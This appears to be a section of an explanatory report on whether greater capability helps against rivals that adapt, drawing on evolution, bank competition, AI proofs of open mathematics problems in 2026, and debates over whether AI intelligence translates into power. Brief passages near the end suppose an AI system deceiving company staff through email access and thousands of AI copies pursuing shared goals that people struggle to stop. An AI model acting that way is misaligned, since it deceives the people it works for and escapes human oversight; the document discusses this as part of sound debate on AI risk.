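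Later work supports the finding that improvement slowed. In 2024 Alejandro Couce and colleagues reported that the benefits available from new mutations had shrunk sharply as the bacteria adapted. But a formula fitted to 50,000 generations can't show that improvement will continue forever, and comparison with the ancestor measures improvement only on this particular diet. All twelve populations soon lost the ability to grow on ribose, another sugar, which none of them had needed. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the beginning.

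The bacteria were also competing with each other. A mutation spreads by helping its carriers outgrow their neighbours, and once every cell in the flask has it, it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others. The accumulated gains still show when the bacteria are compared with their ancestor. Even in the flask, the bacteria became part of each other's environment. When Benjamin Good and colleagues studied the bacteria's DNA over 60,000 generations, they found that in most populations two lineages had lived side by side for thousands of generations, neither able to drive out the other.

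Lenski's flask experiment can measure how much better the bacteria have become at a fixed task, but it leaves out parasites and predators, so it can't show how much of that gain would remain if they evolved in response. Decaestecker's pond study measures that response in a natural population, but it can't separate the effect of rivals from that of other changes in the pond as clearly, because conditions there were changing too.

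### Did predators and prey make each other clever?

Intelligence may not evolve in the same way as speed or resistance to disease. In 1973, the psychologist Harry Jerison argued that predators and prey had driven each other to evolve larger brains. He divided each fossil animal's brain size by the size expected for a living mammal of the same body weight, so a ratio of 1 is the modern average. The average ratio rose over time in both predators and prey.

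| | Hoofed mammals | Carnivores | Carnivores' average divided by hoofed mammals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic groups | 0.18 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| About 66 to 23 million years ago | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| About 23 to 3 million years ago | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Living species | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

Jerison thought that carnivores stayed ahead of their prey at every stage while both improved. But whether the balance held depends on the measure, as it did with chess computers. The gap between their average relative brain sizes shrank from 0.26 to 0.15, and the ratio fell by half. If relative brain size measured the skill that matters in a hunt, the prey would have been catching up.

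The palaeontologist Leonard Radinsky re-examined the fossil evidence in 1978. He agreed that relative brain size had increased, but disputed that carnivores had kept a consistent lead over the hoofed mammals of their time. Such a lead is hard to establish because an extinct animal's body weight has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in relative brain size. Averages for whole groups also don't match hunters with the animals they hunted.

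Newer fossils complicate the timing. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported that for about 10 million years after the extinction of the dinosaurs, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell. It rose later, and they suggested that this was partly because of competition in more crowded ecosystems. That fits an arms race, but it doesn't show that the race was between predators and prey.

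Experiments can test whether a bigger brain helps an animal escape predators, which is one link in the argument. In a study published in 2015, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies, then released about 4,800 of them into artificial streams with a predatory fish, the pike cichlid. Large-brained females survived about 13.5% better than small-brained ones. Brain size made no difference to males' survival, possibly because their bright colours attracted predators anyway. Larger brains also had drawbacks, since in earlier work the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young.

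The cichlids in this experiment had not evolved in response to the guppies, so it measured the value of a better brain against a fixed kind of opponent. It also started with larger-brained guppies, so it did not test whether predators cause larger brains to evolve. Kieran Samuk and colleagues tested this in 2018 with experimental populations of sticklebacks, another small fish, and found that populations living with predators did not evolve larger brains. Among wild Trinidadian killifish, Matthew Walsh and colleagues found that males living with predators had smaller brains than males living without them. Growing armour, hiding or breeding early may be more efficient ways to deal with predators than growing a larger brain.

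### When people became the main hazard

Human brains are about three times as large as those of australopithecines, relatives of ours that lived about 3 million years ago. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that this growth came from an arms race within the species. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed his idea in a 2005 paper on ecological dominance and social competition.

On one account, our ancestors gradually gained the upper hand over predators, hunger and weather. As those hazards killed fewer people, survival and number of children depended more on how well people dealt with one another. People formed coalitions to compete with other coalitions, which gave an advantage to anyone who could predict what allies and enemies would do. Winters do not get colder when people learn to make fire, but a rival group can copy the fire and plan around the first group's plans.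 Each gain therefore created pressure for another, with no obvious limit except the biological burden of the brain.

The argument explains why an arms race could go so far in one species. Chimpanzees also form coalitions and fight neighbouring groups, but their brains have stayed much smaller. The proposed reason is that they never gained the same control over other hazards. The argument therefore depends on when our ancestors gained that control. Their brains were already growing by around 2 million years ago, when leopards and other large cats still hunted our relatives, and it is hard to say how much control they had by then.

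In 2009 Drew Bailey and Geary compared 175 ancient skulls with estimates of climate and population density. Density was the best predictor of brain size, as the theory predicts. But larger brains might also have led to larger populations, and the estimates of density were indirect.

Evidence from other primates points more towards food. Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicted brain size across more than 140 primate species better than group size and other measures of social life. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because ripe fruit is harder to find. These findings are a serious problem for theories that link bigger brains to bigger groups in general, but less of a problem for the theory of Flinn and colleagues, who say that humans were unusual.

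In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a mathematical model of human brain evolution that compared the energy a brain uses with the energy its skills help obtain. The mixture of challenges that best reproduced human brain and body size was about 60% ecological, such as finding food alone, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. These percentages depend on how the model converts skill into energy, but taken at face value they suggest that the arms race Flinn and colleagues consider central played a minor part. In 2024, González-Forero proposed that brain size could have grown without direct selection for it, because it developed together with traits that selection favoured.

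In Žliobaitė's fossil data, the human family is an exception to Van Valen's law. Older species seem to have been at greater risk of extinction, and widespread ones were more likely to spread further. She suggests that this could reflect unusual competition and help to explain why only one human species is left. But the data are few, and the exception is weaker if researchers recognise fewer extinct species, so it may partly reflect how readily they classify fossils as new species.

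### Companies hardened by competition

Companies also face rivals that learn. The organisational theorist William Barnett applied the Red Queen hypothesis to companies, first with Morten Hansen in 1996 and later in his book *The Red Queen among Organizations* (2008). A bank that is losing customers looks for a way to improve. If it finds one, its rival loses customers and has to improve in turn. After many rounds, neither may be ahead of the other, but both may be stronger than a bank that has had no local rivals.

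Barnett tested this on nearly 3,000 banks that operated in Illinois during the twentieth century. The state restricted branches for much of that time, so most competition was local and Barnett could count the rivals a bank had faced in each year of its life. Banks with more recent experience of competition were less likely to fail and more dangerous to other banks. Experience from the distant past tended to have the opposite effect, perhaps because the banks were still using answers to old problems.

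Competition probably explains some of the result simply by removing the weak and leaving the strong, as in the example of tough and fragile genera. But if that were the whole explanation, banks that had survived fierce competition long ago should also have looked tough, and they didn't.

Barnett found a sharper limit among American computer makers, which moved between markets for large mainframes, mid-sized machines and microcomputers. In a 2008 study, he and Elizabeth Pontikes reported that surviving competition made companies more viable in the market where they had competed, but made moving into a new one riskier. This comparison is less clean than one between bacteria in two flasks, because companies choose when to move, and some may have moved because their old business was already failing. Companies that had survived a lot of competition were also especially likely to attempt such moves.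 Barnett and Pontikes think their managers had mistaken success against familiar rivals for a general ability to succeed.

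## When does greater capability change outcomes whatever rivals do?

In 1747 James Lind, a British navy surgeon, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and it didn't become harder to cure as more surgeons learned how. If only one navy had carried lemon juice, it would have had healthier crews than its enemies. It would have lost that advantage once they carried juice too, but their sailors would also have stopped dying of scurvy.

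Some diseases, such as vitamin deficiencies, are fixed obstacles that can't adapt to treatment, but bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. An open problem in mathematics is a purer example of a fixed obstacle, because whether a conjecture is true doesn't depend on who is trying to prove it.

### Sixty-eight problems that didn't change

Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7. If you pick some of them and add them up, no other selection gives the same total. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open problems behind, conjectured that the largest number in such a set can't be very small. If the set has n members, he thought, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. (With four members, 2^n is 16, and 7 is a little under half of that.)

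Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems, including this conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

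Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. That is a small difference, but Astra's solutions were not flukes. Including later attempts, it solved one problem in all six tries and the other in all four. The other models had only one try at each problem, so they might have solved one with more.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra also disproved the conjecture about sums and proved two more. Altogether these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Astra tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each without solving them.

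By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks them. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The problems had not changed since August, so the count could rise only because the solvers had become more capable or had tried harder.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the test, explains why a fixed list and a fixed budget are useful. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. It also warns that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. However, having to write in Lean may hide some ability. An OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

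### The proof and the credit for it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. That is on the order of 10,000 times what Epoch AI allowed for one Erdős problem.

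Rivals could not have changed whether the equations break down, but they greatly affected who got the credit. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced solutions to several closely related problems. OpenAI had begun its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work, and it acknowledges that they solved one of those problems first. Both groups relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

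A similar race followed in November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture mathematicians had widely believed for decades. Hours later, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. If both proofs are correct, the second doesn't reduce the mathematical value of the first, but only one person can be the first to prove the conjecture. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of collected news headlines, reports that the Clay Institute hadn't decided who should get the prize.

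Being first is a positional good. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things whose value depends on one's standing relative to others. Suppose ten families want the only two houses with a view of a bay. If every family's income doubles, the same two families outbid the others and pay about twice as much. All ten families could use the extra income to buy more food or better medicine, but eight would still have no house with a view. Education is partly positional. A nurse's training helps her patients however many other nurses have it, but it helps her get a particular job only if other applicants lack it.

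People seem to treat some goods as more positional than others. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported on a survey of staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. About half would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, even though prices were the same. Far fewer would accept shorter holidays in order to have longer ones than other people.

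Profit is partly positional too, but customers keep benefiting from an invention after competitors have copied it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

Competition for credit can also damage the work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but they published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one of the papers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the result probably stands, but the paper explains it wrongly.

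Even a correct solution to a famous problem may change little outside mathematics. In November, a committee of five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof of the first part of another Millennium problem, the part concerning whether Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions are extremely accurate. The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people like him would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

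Other results directly affect contests between rivals. AIAIAI.FYI lists a report from December that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If such a flaw turned out to be usable, anyone who found it could exploit it, but whoever found it first could read other people's messages until they changed their ciphers.

### Rivals that never catch up

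A rival who can't respond to greater capability is almost a fixed obstacle. Chollet wrote that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring proportionally exceptional power over one's circumstances. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answered that from a chimpanzee's point of view, humans have exactly that kind of power. He also compared the present with 1517, when someone shown the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky thinks a similar but much larger gap separates people from chimpanzees, who can't prepare for what people do because they can't understand it in advance.

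The main objection is that accumulated culture and large numbers of people produced these outcomes, rather than individual brains. People in 1517 had the same kind of brains as we do but no air conditioners, which supports this objection. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time it had no cities or metal tools.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) of Robert Burke and William Wills, two explorers who were intelligent enough to survive in the Australian interior but lacked the local knowledge. They died of hunger in 1861 in an area where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers knew that the Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, but they didn't prepare it the same way, which probably left in a substance that destroys vitamin B1.

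But chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, and they haven't built up anything comparable. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. She did better than him at some physical tasks but never learned to speak. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, though, and later experimenters did teach apes some signs. The objection shows that brains weren't enough, but it doesn't show that they mattered little, because culture can accumulate only in brains that can absorb it.

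A group's ability isn't simply the sum of its members' abilities. Yudkowsky points to a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky attributes the result to how slowly people share what they know. Chess suits his argument because one good idea can decide a game. Numbers would matter more in building a dam, which a thousand ordinary builders would finish long before one brilliant builder.

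### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract ideas, but the most powerful people aren't the best at that. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work with you. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate.

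The argument about Stalin doesn't work against Legg and Hutter's version, because they average over many environments and Stalin's record comes from only one. To test him properly, we would have to start him many times from different positions, most of them without a party or a secret police. His office was a resource, like a fast machine in a chess tournament, rather than part of his capability. (He did have to win the office first, and he came from a poor family in Georgia.)

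This reply does not refute Patel's point about where power comes from, and some evidence supports it. In a 2018 study of Swedish chief executives who had taken tests for military service, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the median head of a large company was in roughly the top 17% of men for cognitive ability. So about one Swedish man in six scored at least as well, and hardly any of them ran a large company. But the executives were well above average, which suggests that ability helps, and comparisons between people can't show what a far larger gap in ability would do.

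A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Patel's essay that humans need leaders because somebody has to combine their different talents. A single AI system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's. Thousands of nearly identical copies could then pursue the same goals together, in ways people would find hard to prevent.

OpenAI's mathematical agents show that thousands of copies can work on one problem, but OpenAI's staff divided them into groups, suggested versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between groups. A proof also doesn't need anyone's consent, whereas copies trying to run a country would need voters to support them or soldiers to obey them, unless they controlled enough machinery to do without people. Patel still expects AI to become powerful, but through automated companies outcompeting everyone else in ordinary business rather than one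 AI outthinking everyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also separate capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that humans owe most of their power to technology rather than biology. On this view, the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading, because people can use AI to increase their own power, while chimpanzees can't use our inventions. They add that people can limit what an AI system can access even if they can't limit how capable it becomes.

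A more capable system can do more with the same access. If a company gives an AI system access to its email account, a weak system might answer routine questions, while a strong one could negotiate contracts or deceive the staff. The owner of a strong system also has a reason to give it more access, particularly if competitors are already doing so.

### Clever people and clever countries

Patel supports his argument with work by the economist Garett Jones, who found that intelligence matters much more for a country's income than for a person's. Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages, while across countries, one extra point in the average score goes with roughly 6% or 7% higher income per person. Someone who scores ten points more than another person in the same country would therefore earn about 10% more on average, while a country whose average is ten points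 higher would have an income per person between 80% and nearly 100% higher.

Both figures are slopes, which are fairer to compare than correlations. Averaging over millions of people removes much of the effect of individual luck, so correlations would probably be higher across countries than across individuals even if one person's intelligence didn't benefit anyone else.

Jones and Joel Schneider found in 2010 that immigrants in the United States earned about 1% more for each extra point in their home country's average IQ score. This seems to be the smaller, personal part of the effect, which immigrants keep when they move, while the rest depends on the country they live in. Jones argues that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them because cleverer societies save more and cooperate better. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine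 and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, became rich.

The national scores are much less reliable than the wage data. Many of them come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who published figures for 185 countries in 2002. They had test results for only 81 of these and estimated the others from neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small or unrepresentative groups. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but a 2010 systematic review by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues put it at about 82. Wicherts and his colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe.

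Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used better data, from international mathematics and science tests taken by pupils in 50 countries. A country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher (the gap between an average pupil and one who beats 84% of the others) grew about 2 percentage points a year faster between 1960 and 2000. Over forty years, that makes a country's income more than twice what it would otherwise have been. However, some of the tests took place after much of the growth they were meant to explain. In a 2017 paper, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker link.

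Wealth can also raise test scores. James Feyrer and colleagues studied the introduction of iodised salt in the United States in 1924, which prevented iodine deficiency, a condition that harms the developing brain. They estimated that it raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. A country that can afford such measures will have higher scores because it is rich. Good government could also raise both scores and incomes, making the link between them look like an effect of intelligence. The immigrants' wages can't show which explanation is right, since people who move to the United States gain its courts, roads and machinery as well as clever colleagues.

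### What faster thinking cannot shorten

Workers from poor countries often earn several times as much in the United States as people with the same schooling earn at home. This fits the other claim in Chollet's essay, that our environment, rather than our brain, limits what we can do. He argued that a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who would never have learned to read, could not have done much with her gifts, and that people with very high IQs today don't take over the world.

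Yudkowsky answered that people's brains are too alike for this to prove much. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster while their computers ran at the usual speed, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up by a factor of perhaps 50. If only the computers became 1,000 times faster, he would expect a factor of at most about 5.

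Yudkowsky therefore accepts that surroundings hold thinkers back, and disagrees with Chollet about how much. The disagreement can be put into a formula that engineers call Amdahl's law. If w is the share of a project's time that faster thinking can't shorten, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With s = 1,000, this gives:

| Share of time that faster thinking can't shorten | Overall speed-up |
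|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 2% | 48 |
| 0% | 1,000 |

A factor of 50 corresponds to a share of about 2%, while someone who thinks intelligence is not the bottleneck must believe the share is large. The share varies between fields. A mathematician rarely has to wait for an experiment, which helps to explain how AI agents could settle the Navier–Stokes problem in days. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however clever the doctors are.

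Yudkowsky adds that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. A better chemist might find a working drug in three trials where others need thirty, even if each trial takes as long as before. She would find the drug sooner whether or not other chemists had also improved.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Some limits apply to every agent, however capable. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. The number of useful days is

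log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

which here is log₂(64), or six. Halving the initial error buys one more day. Making it about 1,000 times smaller, which would take an enormous number of instruments, buys only ten. If every forecaster gains a day, none gets ahead of the others, but a farmer has an extra day to bring in the hay.

In real weather the errors grow at different rates. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that making the initial errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, had argued in 1969 that the smallest disturbances grow so quickly that no improvement in measurement could extend forecasts past a certain limit. Zhang and colleagues put that limit at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

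The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply this reasoning to strategy in their 2022 essay *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*. They argue that a complex model's advantage over a simple one shrinks as predictions reach further ahead. For example, a supercomputer can hardly improve on the seasonal average when forecasting the weather three months from now. They therefore expect AI's advantage to be largest in short-term tasks with quick feedback. Human leaders could use AI for those tasks and keep long-range decisions for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

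However, a strategist can do well without seeing far ahead. A captain with a six-day forecast can cross an ocean by adjusting the course every morning. An agent that notices changes sooner and revises its plans more often can gain a large advantage through many small corrections, even if it can't predict where it will be in a year. The leaders Barak and Edelman describe could do the same with AI's help, if they could trust its advice and had time to act on it.

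A limit that applies to everyone may still be far off. Yudkowsky accepts that no mind can expand faster than light or use more atoms than exist, but he points out that a supernova's heat is also finite, and a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.
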